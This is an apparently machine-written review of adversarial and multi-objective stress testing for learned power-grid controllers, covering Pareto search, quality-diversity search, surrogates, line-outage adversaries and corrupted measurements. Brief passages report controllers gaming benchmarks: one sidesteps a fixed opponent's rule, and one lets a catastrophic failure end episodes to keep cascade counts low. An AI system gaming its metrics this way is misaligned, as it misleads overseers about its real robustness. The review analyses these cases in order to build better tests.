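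Physical plausibility is partly a matter of solving the grid's equations. Xiao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Operationally Feasible Synthetic Power-Grid Scenarios via Learning the AC-Operable Joint Distribution*, check whether a full power-flow calculation converges for an artificial grid, and then compute

$$s = e^{-\tau \lVert \mathbf v \rVert_1},$$

where $\mathbf v$ lists every violation of a voltage, line or generator limit and $\tau$ sets how fast the score falls. A grid with no violations scores 1. In a stress test, this check makes sense for the starting state only, because violations later in the episode are what the adversary wants to cause. For the rest of the episode, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, offer a different criterion: an episode is valid if the environment's own rules allow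 every state to be reached from the first. They object that many adversarial attacks alter states directly and so create situations that could never arise. An adversary that only chooses outages and lets the simulator calculate the consequences avoids this problem, as long as the simulator is accurate.

The last objective is the size of the disturbance, such as the number of lines lost or the error added to a measurement. Smaller is better, because failing after one outage is a more worrying weakness than failing after six.

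### Which objectives conflict

More severe failure scenarios usually involve more outages and are less likely. Each additional outage usually increases the damage, but if outages are independent and each has a probability of 0.001, it also makes the scenario a thousand times less likely. Some outages reduce the damage instead, because disconnecting a line can relieve congestion. Elia's tool considers disconnecting lines for this reason.

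When outages are independent, scenarios with fewer outages are usually more likely, so using both likelihood and small size as search objectives adds little. The two objectives can rank scenarios differently when one storm takes out several lines, since that may be more likely than two unrelated faults.

Severity also conflicts with avoidability, because the worst blackouts tend to follow disturbances that no controller could handle. Diversity can conflict with any of the other objectives, because it pushes the search away from the region where it has been most successful.

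### Pareto dominance

One scenario dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. "Good" here means good for the adversary. With objectives $f_1, \dots, f_m$ to maximise, $x$ dominates $y$ if

$$f_i(x) \ge f_i(y) \text{ for all } i, \quad\text{and}\quad f_j(x) > f_j(y) \text{ for some } j.$$

The Pareto front is the set of scenarios that no other found scenario dominates. The five scenarios below are invented.

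| Scenario | Log₁₀ probability | Load lost (MW) | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 50 | Yes |
| B | −4 | 400 | Yes |
| C | −4 | 300 | No, B dominates it |
| D | −5 | 450 | Yes |
| E | −7 | 900 | Yes |

B dominates C because the two are equally likely but B loses 100 megawatts more. No scenario dominates D, because A and B are more likely but lose less load, and E loses more but is a hundred times less likely. The front is always provisional, so D would drop off it if the search later found an equally likely scenario that loses 500 megawatts.

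A simpler method is to add the objectives together with a weight $w$ and search for the highest total:

$$\text{score} = \text{megawatts lost} + w \times \log_{10}(\text{probability}).$$

D scores $450 - 5w$, B scores $400 - 4w$ and E scores $900 - 7w$. D beats B only if $w$ is below 50, and beats E only if $w$ is above 225, so no weight ever selects it. On a graph, the straight line from B to E passes through 567 megawatts at D's probability, and D lies 117 below that. As $w$ rises from zero, the winner is first E, then B from about 167, then A from 350. Trying more weights would not help. (Risk-adjusted severity, which multiplies the loss by the probability, also reduces the two numbers to a single ranking.)

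This matters if D is, say, the only voltage collapse among the five, or the only failure that a better controller would have prevented. A tester can still find D without a Pareto search by maximising the load lost among scenarios with a probability of at least 0.00001, but this method needs a separate search for each probability threshold.

A weighted sum is enough when all the objectives are convex, because every point on the front is then the best one for some set of weights. *Learning to Attack* (2026), which concerns corrupted inputs to a learning algorithm, uses this result, and its three objectives are convex by construction. There is no reason to expect convexity on a grid, where outages and load shedding happen in discrete steps.

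Adding objectives makes dominance less useful for narrowing the list of scenarios. Among 50 scenarios with independent random scores, four or five would be on the front on average with two objectives, compared with about 35 with all six. A tester could instead use plausibility as a filter and limit the size of the disturbance, leaving fewer objectives for the search to trade off.

### NSGA-II, step by step

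NSGA-II is an evolutionary algorithm from 2002 that is still a common choice for this kind of search. It starts with a population of $N$ scenarios, scores each on every objective, and repeats the following steps.

1. It sorts the population into fronts. The first front contains every scenario that no other dominates. The algorithm sets those aside, finds the undominated scenarios among the rest to form the second front, and continues until none remain.
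2. It calculates a crowding distance for each scenario, which measures how far away its neighbours on the same front are.
3. It chooses parents by tournament. Two random scenarios compete, and the one on the better front wins. If they are on the same front, the one with the larger crowding distance wins.
4. It combines and alters the parents to create $N$ new scenarios, for example by taking some outages from each parent and moving one of them to another hour.
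5. It merges old and new scenarios, sorts all $2N$ into fronts again, and fills the next population from the first front downwards. If a front is too big for the remaining places, the scenarios with the largest crowding distances get them.

The crowding distance of scenario $i$ is

$$d_i = \sum_{m} \frac{f_m^{\text{above}} - f_m^{\text{below}}}{f_m^{\max} - f_m^{\min}},$$

where "above" and "below" are its nearest neighbours on objective $m$. The scenarios at either end of a front get an infinite distance, so they stay for as long as possible.

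In the invented example, A, B, D and E form the first front and C forms the second. B's neighbours are A and D, so its crowding distance is $2/4 + 400/850 = 0.97$. D's neighbours are B and E, so its crowding distance is $3/4 + 500/850 = 1.34$. With room for only three scenarios, NSGA-II would keep A and E, which are at the ends of the front, and D, and discard B. Yet B is ten times as likely as D and loses only 50 megawatts less, so many engineers would want to see it first. Crowding distance spreads the population along the front without accounting for which failures matter. The tester should therefore save every failure the search finds, including those that drop out of the population.

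### Keeping the best scenario of each kind

Quality-diversity search is a more direct way to get variety. The tester chooses a few features, divides their possible values into cells, and keeps the best scenario found in each cell. *Which Model Belongs in the Loop?* (Bannmüller, Arowolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how MAP-Elites, a widely used version, works in Elia's tool. The algorithm picks scenarios at random from the occupied cells, alters them and scores the results. It stores each new scenario in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or if the new scenario scores strictly higher than the one already there.

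The candidates in Elia's tool are grid topologies that might relieve congestion. Bannmüller and colleagues used 225 cells, one for each combination of two features: the number of split substations (0 to 4) and the switching distance from the original layout (0 to 44). In a stress test, the candidates would be scenarios, and the features might be the region that loses supply and whether the cause is overload or voltage. A Pareto search on likelihood and severity alone would discard scenario C because B dominates it, but a search with these features would keep C if it blacked out a different region from B. The choice of features matters because the search keeps only one failure per cell, even when failures in the same cell differ in ways the features don't capture.

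MAP-Elites already works at the scale of real grids. According to Westerbeck and colleagues, Elia's tool evaluates tens of thousands of topologies per second and completes a run in under 15 minutes, and planners at two European transmission operators are evaluating it. The tool does conventional grid optimisation and does not test a learned controller. Each candidate is a fixed layout, whereas a stress test would have to run the controller through an entire episode to score one scenario.

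### Replacing most simulations with a surrogate

A surrogate is a model that predicts the result of a simulation with less computation. Bartlett and colleagues used a small neural network, trained on up to 10,000 scenarios from the controller's own training logs, each labelled as a failure or a success. The search uses the network's predicted failure score instead of running the simulator. With 50 scenarios per generation and up to 50 generations, one search scores up to about 2,500 candidates and selects one to simulate. Simulating that many week-long grid episodes would take 14 hours at the speed assumed earlier.

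Zolfagharian and colleagues also guided an evolutionary search with a model trained to predict faults. On two simple benchmark tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill, the search found significantly more faults than random testing with the same number of episodes.

The final simulation reveals when a failure predicted by the surrogate does not happen, but it cannot reveal a blackout the surrogate missed, because the search moves away from low-scoring scenarios and never simulates them. Rare failures are the most likely to be missed this way. A type of failure that occurs once in 10,000 episodes has a 37% chance of being absent from 10,000 training examples, and otherwise will probably appear only once or twice. Training logs also record the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the controller, which may differ from those of the finished one.

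A surrogate has to put scenarios in the right order, even if its megawatt predictions are inaccurate. Bannmüller and colleagues tested this on grid topologies by comparing rankings from a full optimisation with rankings from calculations that take less compute. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 if half the pairs are in the wrong order. Two of the calculations left generator output fixed, and the more detailed of these was alternating-current power flow. Its rankings were much worse on the topologies its own search visited than on a set prepared beforehand. For each grid situation, the two sets typically had only 11–14% of their topologies in common. A search tends to select scenarios that its surrogate overrates, so testing the surrogate's accuracy on stored data can make a tester overconfident.

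They also found that calculations that let generators respond to the new topology guided the search better than those that held generation fixed, and that this mattered more than whether the calculations used linear or full physics. A tester building a surrogate for a learned controller should probably account for the controller's response before making the power flow more precise.

Keeping a varied archive offers some protection against a poor surrogate. On a 118-bus network, the topology that scored best under the fixed-generation calculations often made congestion more expensive to resolve, but the archive usually contained other topologies that reduced the cost. On a 793-bus network, no topology in the archive reduced it.

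### What multi-objective tests found on other machines

García, Majadas and Fernández (2020), in *Learning adversarial attack policies through multi-objective reinforcement learning*, gave an adversary two objectives: to reduce a learned policy's performance as much as possible, and to attack as little as possible. The adversary corrupted the policy's observations and had to plan ahead, since an attack that achieves little now may cause a failure later. García and colleagues traced Pareto fronts between the two objectives on four standard tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and the video game Breakout, and found that the objectives conflict. A tester can read from the front how much performance the policy loses at each level of attack, which is more informative than a single worst case. A later perturbation agent reduced the two objectives to one.

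Bartlett and colleagues built INDAGO-Nexus by extending INDAGO, which maximises only predicted failure, to maximise diversity as well. At the end of each search, INDAGO-Nexus adds one scenario from the front to an archive and starts again, measuring diversity against everything in the archive. Bartlett and colleagues ran both tools 50 times on three learned agents, none of them a grid controller: a car that parks, a car that follows a track and a humanoid robot that walks.

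| Agent | Median unique failures, INDAGO | Median unique failures, INDAGO-Nexus | Change in time to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 5 | 7 (+40%) | −18% |
| Driving | 3 | 5.5 (+83%) | −67% |
| Walking | 1 | 1 | −36% |

On the parking task, INDAGO-Nexus found more kinds of failure but fewer failures in total, with a median of 10 versus 14.5. That is a good trade-off for a developer who wants to know what to repair. On the walking robot, INDAGO-Nexus did not find more kinds of failure, and it found only one failure in total versus two.

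The savings in time are less convincing than the counts. INDAGO took almost the same time to reach its first failure in every parking run, with a median of 150.53 and an interquartile range of 0.03. This suggests that the runs had a fixed length, because the times would probably vary more if they depended on how hard the failure was to find. INDAGO-Nexus stops a search once the front no longer improves, so part of its advantage may come from this stopping rule rather than the second objective. Some of the driving configurations also ran on a different computer, where the results came considerably faster.

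The rule for choosing one scenario from the front also made a large difference, and the better rule depended on the agent. Bartlett and colleagues recommend the knee point, which offers the best compromise between the objectives. In the five-scenario example it would be B, which lies furthest outside the line from A to E once both scales are normalised. On parking, choosing the knee point led to as many as 7 unique failures, while choosing the highest predicted failure led to only 3 or 4, fewer than the single-objective tool found. On driving, choosing the highest predicted failure did better, with 6 unique failures compared with 5 to 5.5 for the knee point.

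Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, found much smaller differences in effectiveness. In simulation, their adversary directed two other vehicles around a learned driving system to try to make the system violate two requirements at once, such as keeping a safe distance and completing the route. They tested ten pairs of requirements on six roads. The single-objective adversary maximised the sum of both scores with equal weights, while the multi-objective one trained a single neural network across many different weightings.

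The multi-objective adversary caused more episodes that violated both requirements (a normalised average of 0.323 against 0.272), while the single-objective one caused more severe violations, but both differences were small or negligible. The number of collisions did not differ significantly. The clear difference was in variety, with a randomly chosen diversity score from the multi-objective method being higher than one from the single-objective method about 81% of the time.

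Neither study compares a weighted sum with a Pareto search on the same objectives. Bartlett and colleagues compared a tool that rewards diversity with one that does not, so their result supports adding diversity as an objective. They did not try a weighted sum of the two objectives, so their result does not show that the objectives have to stay separate. Wu and colleagues gave both adversaries the same pair of objectives, which makes theirs the better test of whether a weighted sum is enough. But their multi-objective method also adds up weighted scores, using many weightings instead of one, so it does not steer the search toward a scenario like D.

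Wu and colleagues also found that a second objective is of little use when the adversary can rarely make the system violate it. The driving system almost never violated the requirement on time to collision, and in all four pairs of objectives that included it, the single-objective method did better on more measures. The researchers suggest that the task had in effect become a search on the other objective alone. On a grid, the same might happen if the tester chooses frequency as one of two objectives and the simulator balances generation and load automatically.

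### How far grid research has come

Interdiction research searches for damaging outages on power grids, but it generally maximises one objective and turns the others into constraints. *Exact and Heuristic Approaches for the Stochastic N-k Interdiction in Power Grids* (2024) maximises the expected load shed for a fixed number of lost components. *Credible Interdiction for Transmission Systems* (Sundar, Misra and colleagues, 2019) makes the outages more plausible by requiring the lost components to be close together or connected, as they might be after a natural disaster. *Cost Restrained Hybrid Attacks in Power Grids* (2020) uses a budget as the constraint and leaves a multi-objective version for future work. No multi-objective interdiction study of a power grid appears to have followed.

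Solving the problem with the constraint set to one lost component, then two, then three gives the worst loss at each size, and the undominated results form the Pareto front between size and severity. Unlike a weighted sum, this method can find points like D. The front would still describe the network rather than a learned controller, because the defender in these models is an optimiser that responds as well as the grid allows. The 2024 and 2026 models also use the linear approximation of power flow, which leaves out voltage collapse.

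Researchers have used Pareto methods to design learned grid controllers. *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) looks for control policies that balance resilience to single outages against the number of topology changes an operator must make each day. Nobody appears to have published a Pareto search for disturbances that make a learned grid controller fail, although the related work spans several fields with different vocabularies, so an example may exist under another name. Such an experiment should include a weighted-sum adversary with the same objectives and number of simulations, because without one it could not show whether any gain came from the Pareto search or from the additional objectives alone.

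## Simulated tests that disconnect lines and generators

Most tests of learned grid controllers disconnect power lines while the controller runs. The N-1 rule also covers the loss of a power plant, but the opponents in RTE's competitions disconnect only lines, and researchers who built their own adversaries have generally done the same. A generator outage in Grid2Op would change power flows, but it would reveal little about frequency because the simulator balances generation and load itself.

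Some adversaries randomly choose which line to disconnect, and others follow a fixed rule, often with a random element. A few learn from the controller's failures.

### A trained adversary against competition winners

*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* describes an early test with a trained adversary. The adversary receives the same grid state as the controller and can only disconnect a line or wait. The controller's reward is positive at every step the grid runs and zero after a blackout. The adversary's reward is the negative of this, so it does best by causing a blackout early. As with Fischer and colleagues' attacker, the reward does not account for probability.

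The researchers let the adversary attack once every 50 steps, or about four hours, and limited its targets to roughly a sixth of the lines. Their larger network, which they call the 118-bus grid, is a section of that grid with 36 substations and 59 lines, so the adversary had about ten lines to choose from. They tested two winners of the 2020 L2RPN competitions, KAIST and PARL, on ten scenarios of up to 864 steps (three days). The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the average reward in brackets. KAIST's rewards are on a scale from −100 to 100, and PARL's are unscaled, in thousands.

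| Adversary | KAIST, 14-bus | KAIST, 118-bus | PARL, 118-bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 (73.8) | 738 (41.2) | 864 (772.9) |
| Random line | 343 (19.0) | 55 (−67.6) | 104 (94.7) |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 322 (18.9) | 44 (−69.7) | 155 (139.9) |
| Trained | 160 (−15.4) | 35 (−80.8) | 7 (6.0) |

On the larger grid, random outages cut KAIST's average survival from 738 steps to 55. The trained adversary cut it by only 20 steps more than random outages did, and with standard errors of 8 and 6 steps, that difference is about twice its own standard error. Training the adversary made a much larger difference against PARL, which lasted 104 steps under random outages and 7 under the trained adversary. The adversary could attack only once in 50 steps, so an average of 7 means that a single well-chosen outage was usually enough to make PARL fail. The test was easier for PARL when outages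 favoured heavily loaded lines than when lines were chosen uniformly.

These figures compare the trained adversary with the average random outage. With about ten lines available, a tester could instead try each one as the first outage and keep the worst result, which would take about ten runs per scenario for any given attack time. The paper does not include that comparison, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning improves on a simple exhaustive check. Reinforcement learning's advantage should grow when the adversary can combine several outages.

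#### Attacking a controller the adversary has never met

The results above come from what the researchers call a white-box setting, in which the adversary has access to the controller it will attack, though in practice it needs only the controller's responses. In the transfer setting, the adversary trains against one controller and then attacks another. The researchers added two controllers: NANYANG, which took third place in one of the 2020 competitions, and D3QN, a much weaker baseline. The table again gives steps survived, but from the worst of three attacks.

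| Adversary trained against | KAIST | NANYANG | D3QN |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no adversary) | 790 | 451 | 128 |
| KAIST | 18 | 98 | 27 |
| NANYANG | 118 | 186 | 27 |
| D3QN | 444 | 409 | 25 |

The adversary trained against KAIST did more damage to NANYANG than the one trained against NANYANG. The researchers conclude that it had learned which lines are critical, rather than a quirk of one controller. This is useful to a tester who can't get a vendor's product and has to train the adversary on a substitute. The substitute should be a good controller, though, because the adversary trained against D3QN left KAIST running for 444 steps.

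However, the same result makes the failures harder to interpret, because an outage that defeats several different controllers may reflect a weakness in the network, as in interdiction problems, rather than in the controllers.

The attacks also changed the controllers' ranking. Without an attack, KAIST lasted 339 steps longer than NANYANG, but NANYANG lasted longer against two of the three adversaries, including the strongest.

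### Training on the adversary's outages

The researchers then used the adversary to train a better controller. They trained KAIST normally for 100 epochs (rounds of training), then for another 100 with the trained adversary attacking. For comparison, they also trained versions with random and load-weighted outages.

| Outages during training | Steps, no attack | Steps, random | Steps, load-weighted | Steps, trained adversary |
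|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Load-weighted | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Trained adversary | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training the controller on random outages helped it withstand random outages but not the trained adversary's attacks. Training it on the adversary's outages helped in every scenario, including those without an attack. Without an attack, this version completed all ten evaluation episodes, while every other version had at least one blackout.

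Completing all ten episodes is limited evidence of reliability. The episodes had no attacker, and a controller with a 10% chance of failing each one would still complete all ten 35% of the time. Under attack, the improved controller lasted 333 steps on average, or 39% of an episode.

Even the 333 may make the controller look more robust than it is, because the researchers don't report searching for new attacks on the finished controller. The adversary stayed fixed during this training, so the controller may have learned to handle only the outages that this adversary tends to cause. The researchers left training the attacker and controller in alternation to future work, citing evidence that it converges slowly and does not make the controller more robust.

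### The competitions' fixed opponent

*Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes the fixed opponent that RTE used in its 2020 robustness competition. Once a day, at a random time, the opponent disconnects one of ten lines for four hours. It is more likely to target a line whose load is high relative to that line's average, which makes the attacks dangerous but still spreads them across all ten lines. Omnes and colleagues did not train an opponent because they would have needed reliable and varied controllers to train it against.

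They ran four leading controllers and two baselines on the test sets of two 2020 competitions. The only major difference between the two was the opponent.

| Controller | Developed for the competition with an opponent? | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| binbinchen | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| lujixiang | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| zenghsh3 | No | 58.21 | 19.10 |
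| Reconnect lines only | Baseline | 25.75 | 10.76 |
| Do nothing | Baseline | 0 | 0 |

The controller whose developers had not prepared it for an opponent lost 39 points, compared with 10 to 29 for the other three. This is consistent with adversarial training making controllers more robust, but Omnes and colleagues caution that they had only one strong controller from the competition without an opponent. The other three may also have been better for unrelated reasons. Lujixiang had the top score, 73.73, despite failing one scenario, because it kept energy losses low in the rest.

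#### Preparing for an outage or correcting it afterwards

A controller can survive an outage by keeping the grid in a state where no single loss causes an overload, or by reacting quickly once a line is gone. Competition scores mix the two. To measure preparation alone, Omnes and colleagues paused the grid at every step, simulated the loss of each attackable line and checked for overloads before the controller could respond. Their N-1 reward is

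$$R_t = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\, S_{(j)}, \qquad w_j = \exp\left(-\lambda\,\frac{j-1}{n-1}\right).$$

$S$ is 1 if losing a line causes no overload and 0 if it does, and $S_{(1)}$ is the lowest of these values, so the largest weight falls on the worst outage. $\lambda$ is set so that the worst 20% of outages carry 95% of the weight. For ten lines, $\lambda$ is about 13.5, and a single line whose loss causes an overload lowers the controller's reward by 78% of the maximum. The measure is close to a pass-or-fail check of the N-1 rule, but a grid with one weak point still earns some reward.

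In 24 week-long scenarios without an opponent, rl_agnet had the highest reward almost throughout. Omnes and colleagues also found that, for each of the ten attackable lines, an outage was less likely to cause an overload under rl_agnet than under the baseline that only reconnects lines, so its robustness was not confined to one part of the grid.

Binbinchen and lujixiang did no better on this measure than the reconnection baseline, despite their much higher competition scores. Omnes and colleagues think these two rely on correcting problems after they occur. If so, they would be more vulnerable to a second outage before the correction is complete. An opponent that attacks one line a day can't test for this vulnerability.

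### Sidestepping a fixed opponent

The 2026 competition exposed another weakness of a fixed opponent. The competition's opponent randomly picks one line to attack in each region, and it is four times as likely to pick the most heavily loaded line as the least loaded. It cancels the attack if any attackable line in the region is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues noticed this and had their controller, which has no learned decision rule, keep one attackable line disconnected in each region whenever the grid seemed able to spare it.

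They ran 764 week-long scenarios with and without this trick. It reduced the opponent's attacks from 2,378 to 62, so at least 702 of the 764 runs with the trick contained no unannounced outage. The number of completed scenarios rose from 679 to 706. The controller was evidently robust even without the trick, since it completed 89% of scenarios while facing an average of more than three attacks in each. The extra 27 completions, however, come from a benchmark rule that does not apply to outages caused by storms.

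The same rule penalizes reconnecting lines, which is ordinarily good practice, because reconnecting a line opens its region to attack again. A baseline that only reconnected lines faced 3,513 attacks and completed 92 scenarios, while one that did nothing faced 1,226 attacks and completed 152.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge this and note that an attacker who could choose another line could exploit the redundancy their controller gives up. They recommend adversaries that adapt their timing and targets. A learned controller might discover the trick during training without its developers noticing, because higher rewards would look like greater robustness. Testers should therefore report how many outages actually took place and how many episodes the controller completed.

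### Survival, cascades and controllers with several objectives

*Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* tests a controller against multiple line outages. The controller has two neural networks, one for normal operation and one that takes over when any line's load passes a threshold. The researchers raised the load on a 14-bus grid by 25%, removed one to five of its 20 lines at the start, and had a rule-based opponent disconnect heavily loaded lines at every later step.

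On the paper's survival measure, the grid without a controller scored 70.2 after one initial outage and 0.9 after five. With the controller, it scored 95.1 after one and 99.1 after five. The controller oddly did slightly better with five lines missing. It may have reconnected them early, in which case the number of initial outages would hardly matter. When no line is heavily loaded, the published formula for the opponent disconnects every line, which no grid could survive, so the simulations must have included a further limit that the paper doesn't describe. The paper compares the controller only with having no controller, which is easy to beat on an overloaded grid.

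When the researchers trained the controller to minimise cascading failures, it often let one catastrophic failure end the episode quickly, which kept the cascade count low because no further failures could accumulate. Training for survival time instead lengthened episodes and also greatly reduced cascades. For the same reason, load lost is a safer measure of severity for an adversary than the number of lines that trip, which would make an immediate blackout look mild.

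Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, asked whether controllers with several objectives cope better with outages. Their controllers aimed for low line loading, few switching actions and a topology close to the normal one. The adversary had no such objectives and disconnected lines at random. The table gives the average share of a week that each type of controller survived on a 5-bus grid.

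| Outages | Several objectives | Line loading only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.83% | 82.66% | 12.17 |
| Up to two a day | 97.68% | 58.61% | 39.07 |
| Up to four a day | 90.33% | 66.47% | 23.86 |

(The paper prints the first difference as 10.17, which does not match its own percentages.)

The advantage is large, but the evidence for it is weak. There were only two test scenarios, and the results were erratic. The single-objective controller lasted longer with four outages a day than with two, and the multi-objective one did better with two than with none. The comparison also favours the multi-objective method because it trains a set of controllers for each random seed, and Lautenbacher and colleagues compared the one that survived longest with a single controller trained on line loading. To separate the effect of the extra objectives from the effect of having several attempts,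 they would need to train the same number of single-objective controllers and pick the best of those too.

Staying close to the normal topology still plausibly makes a controller more robust, because a fully connected grid offers more alternative routes when a line fails. Evidence from a much larger set of failures supports this.

### What the grid looks like before a failure

In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) ran each of 1,662 week-long scenarios on a 118-bus grid ten times with each of three controllers. The first controller did nothing, the second changed the topology when a line reached 95% of its limit, and the third also looked for better overall topologies once a line reached 85%. About 80% of all runs failed, giving about 40,000 failures. The outages came from the benchmark's random events, and the study did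 not search for damaging ones.

Lehna and colleagues summarised the state of the grid one step before each failure and sorted the failures into five groups with a clustering algorithm. The two largest groups are very different.

| | Changed topology | Disconnected lines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures | 39% | 30% |
| Substations changed | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Lines out of service | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| Load on the most loaded line | 103% of limit | 143% of limit |

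(The last three rows are averages.) The other groups involve lower consumption, higher generation and higher flows. The labels describe what stands out in the data, not necessarily the causes. For example, the group with higher generation has only 405 failures, and its increases are huge partly because every scenario starts at night, when some generators produce almost nothing.

The do-nothing controller failed mostly with lines disconnected (56%) or with reduced consumption (26%). That leaves at most 18% of its failures for the changed-topology group, so most of that group must come from the two controllers that act. Their switching may have left the grid fragile, or they may have already changed many substations because the grid was in trouble.

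An adversary that uses line loading to measure distance to failure would score a grid at 103% loading as much safer than one at 143%, even though both are five minutes from the end of the episode. Its search would move towards failures with many lost lines and tend to miss the type that learned controllers produce most often. Adding the number of changed substations to the distance measure, or using it as a feature in a quality-diversity search, would help correct this.

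Lehna and colleagues also trained models to predict failures 5, 15 or 25 minutes ahead. The best one distinguished surviving from failing grids 87% of the time. A search could use such a model as a surrogate. However, half of the observations in the data preceded a failure, and failures are much rarer in ordinary operation, so most of the model's alarms there would be false.

### Newer benchmarks with opponents and stress splits

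In 2026, Dogoulis and Cordy tested their controller on a 118-bus benchmark whose built-in opponent can disconnect up to three lines per step, one in each region. Over five unseen weeks of 2,017 steps each, the controller survived 435 steps on average. A standard reinforcement-learning controller lasted 113 steps, and a specialised one adapted from a competition winner lasted 718, or 36% of the week.

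None of these controllers comes close to operating reliably, but the outages may not be the main reason. Dogoulis and Cordy did not run the same grid without the opponent. On a 36-substation grid without an opponent, a controller acting at random lasted only 43 steps, so bad switching alone can end an episode. Their controller also makes only one change at a time, whereas the benchmark allows up to three line changes and three substation changes per step. They think this explains part of the gap between it and the specialised controller.

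Some benchmarks use stress splits instead of an adversary. These are sets of test scenarios that are harsher than those in training, chosen in advance, and identical for every controller. *PowerZooJax* includes two for a task in which the controller decides which of 54 generators to run on a 118-bus grid. One cuts every line's limit to 85% of its rating, and the other raises demand by 15%. Pan and colleagues compared a controller that only minimises cost with one whose training adds a growing penalty for safety violations.

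| Conditions | Overload rate, cost only | Overload rate, with safety penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 6% |
| Line limits cut to 85% | 49% | 16% |
| Demand raised by 15% | 41% | 9% |

The safer controller is better in every row and kept enough generation in reserve under both kinds of stress. But its advantage shrinks from a factor of six under normal conditions to about three with tighter line limits. It is also more expensive, with operating costs of £3.50 million a day against £1.58 million.

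Stress splits take little compute and make comparisons fair, since every controller faces the same conditions. However, they can't target a particular controller's weak point. A controller might pass with every line limit reduced to 85% and still fail when one critical line disconnects at full limits. Because the conditions are public and never change, developers can also tune their controllers to them, as they can with fixed opponents.

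### Which of these failures were avoidable?

The experiments did little to separate avoidable failures from those that no controller could have prevented.

| Source | How the disturbances arose | Check for avoidability |
|---|---|---|
| *Improving Robustness* | Adversary trained against the controller | Excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout |
| Omnes and colleagues | Fixed rule with random choices | None |
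| *Robust Defense* | Fixed rule | None |
| Lautenbacher and colleagues | Random | None |
| Lehna and colleagues | Random events in the benchmark | Failure groups do not separate avoidable from unavoidable |
| Dogoulis and Cordy | The benchmark's own opponent | None |
| Krame Kadurha and colleagues | Fixed rule with random choices | None, but paired runs give some evidence |
| Pan and colleagues | Fixed stress splits | None |

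Excluding lines whose loss causes an immediate blackout is a sensible first step, but it misses outages that inevitably cause a blackout after an hour. It could also exclude tests that reveal real controller faults, if a better-prepared controller would have survived the loss.

Some of the experiments still give indirect evidence that a failure was avoidable. *Improving Robustness* describes a test that cut the same line under the original KAIST controller and under a version trained on the adversary's outages. Under the original, a second line overloaded, and the grid lost stability six steps after the outage and soon blacked out. The retrained version kept the grid running. If both grids were in the same state when the line was cut, the blackout was avoidable.

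Krame Kadurha and colleagues tested their conventional controller in paired runs on 764 scenarios, and it failed in 58. In 33 of those 58, the version that did not open lines to prevent attacks completed the week from the same starting point and with the same random seed. More than half of the failures therefore look avoidable, but this count is rough because the two versions did not face the same outages, and the one that survived may have faced easier ones.

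Replaying the recorded outages against other controllers could settle many more cases. Lehna and colleagues ran three controllers on the same scenarios, and their design would suit these replays well. The replays would take little computation compared with the 50,000 runs needed to collect the failures.

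## Simulated tests that corrupt the controller's measurements

An outage changes the grid itself. A corrupted measurement leaves the grid as it was and changes only the information that reaches the controller. If $s_t$ is the true state and $\delta_t$ is the error in the readings, the controller chooses

$$a_t = \pi(s_t + \delta_t),$$

but the simulator calculates the next state from $s_t$ and $a_t$. The error can therefore do harm only through the controller's own decisions, for example if the controller does nothing while a line overheats. A drifting sensor, a broken data link and deliberate tampering all fit this description. In a test they differ mainly in how the adversary picks $\delta_t$, which is usually at random for faults and with the aim of doing harm for tampering.

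These tests also make it easier to tell which failures were avoidable. The tester can rerun the same episode with true readings. If the controller survives, the actions it took in that run would have prevented the failure in the corrupted one. This doesn't prove that a controller could have chosen those actions from the corrupted readings alone.

### Random errors and chosen errors

Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, tested a learned controller with ordinary sensor noise. They used the layout of a real German low-voltage grid and a simulated future year with more solar panels, electric cars and heat pumps. The controller could read and adjust equipment at only 10% of the buses. With accurate readings and an accurate grid model, it reduced the total size of the limit violations by 98.9%. They then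 added random noise at several multiples of the meter manufacturer's stated accuracy, and the result hardly changed. Training the controller on a grid model with slightly wrong line parameters reduced its performance more, but the controller still removed most violations.

The noise averages zero, however, and the controller acts several times in a row on updated readings, so it can probably correct a mistake at the next step. This noise model doesn't represent a sensor stuck at one value, which would repeat the same error every time.

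Errors chosen to mislead the controller are much more harmful than random ones. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration with an adversary that could query the controller but had no access to its parameters. The adversary estimated which small changes to the readings would move the controller's action furthest from its normal choice. Chen and colleagues limited these changes to 5% on a normalised scale and compared them with random errors under the same limit. The table gives average rewards on a 39-bus voltage task for the reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and A2C, where higher is better.

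| Controller | True readings | Random errors | Chosen errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, optimises with a linear grid model | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| Learned with PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| Learned with A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

Deliberately chosen measurement errors made the learned controllers' penalties more than five times as large, while the conventional controller's rose by about 70%. The PPO controller did better with random errors than with true readings, which suggests that its training had not gone well.

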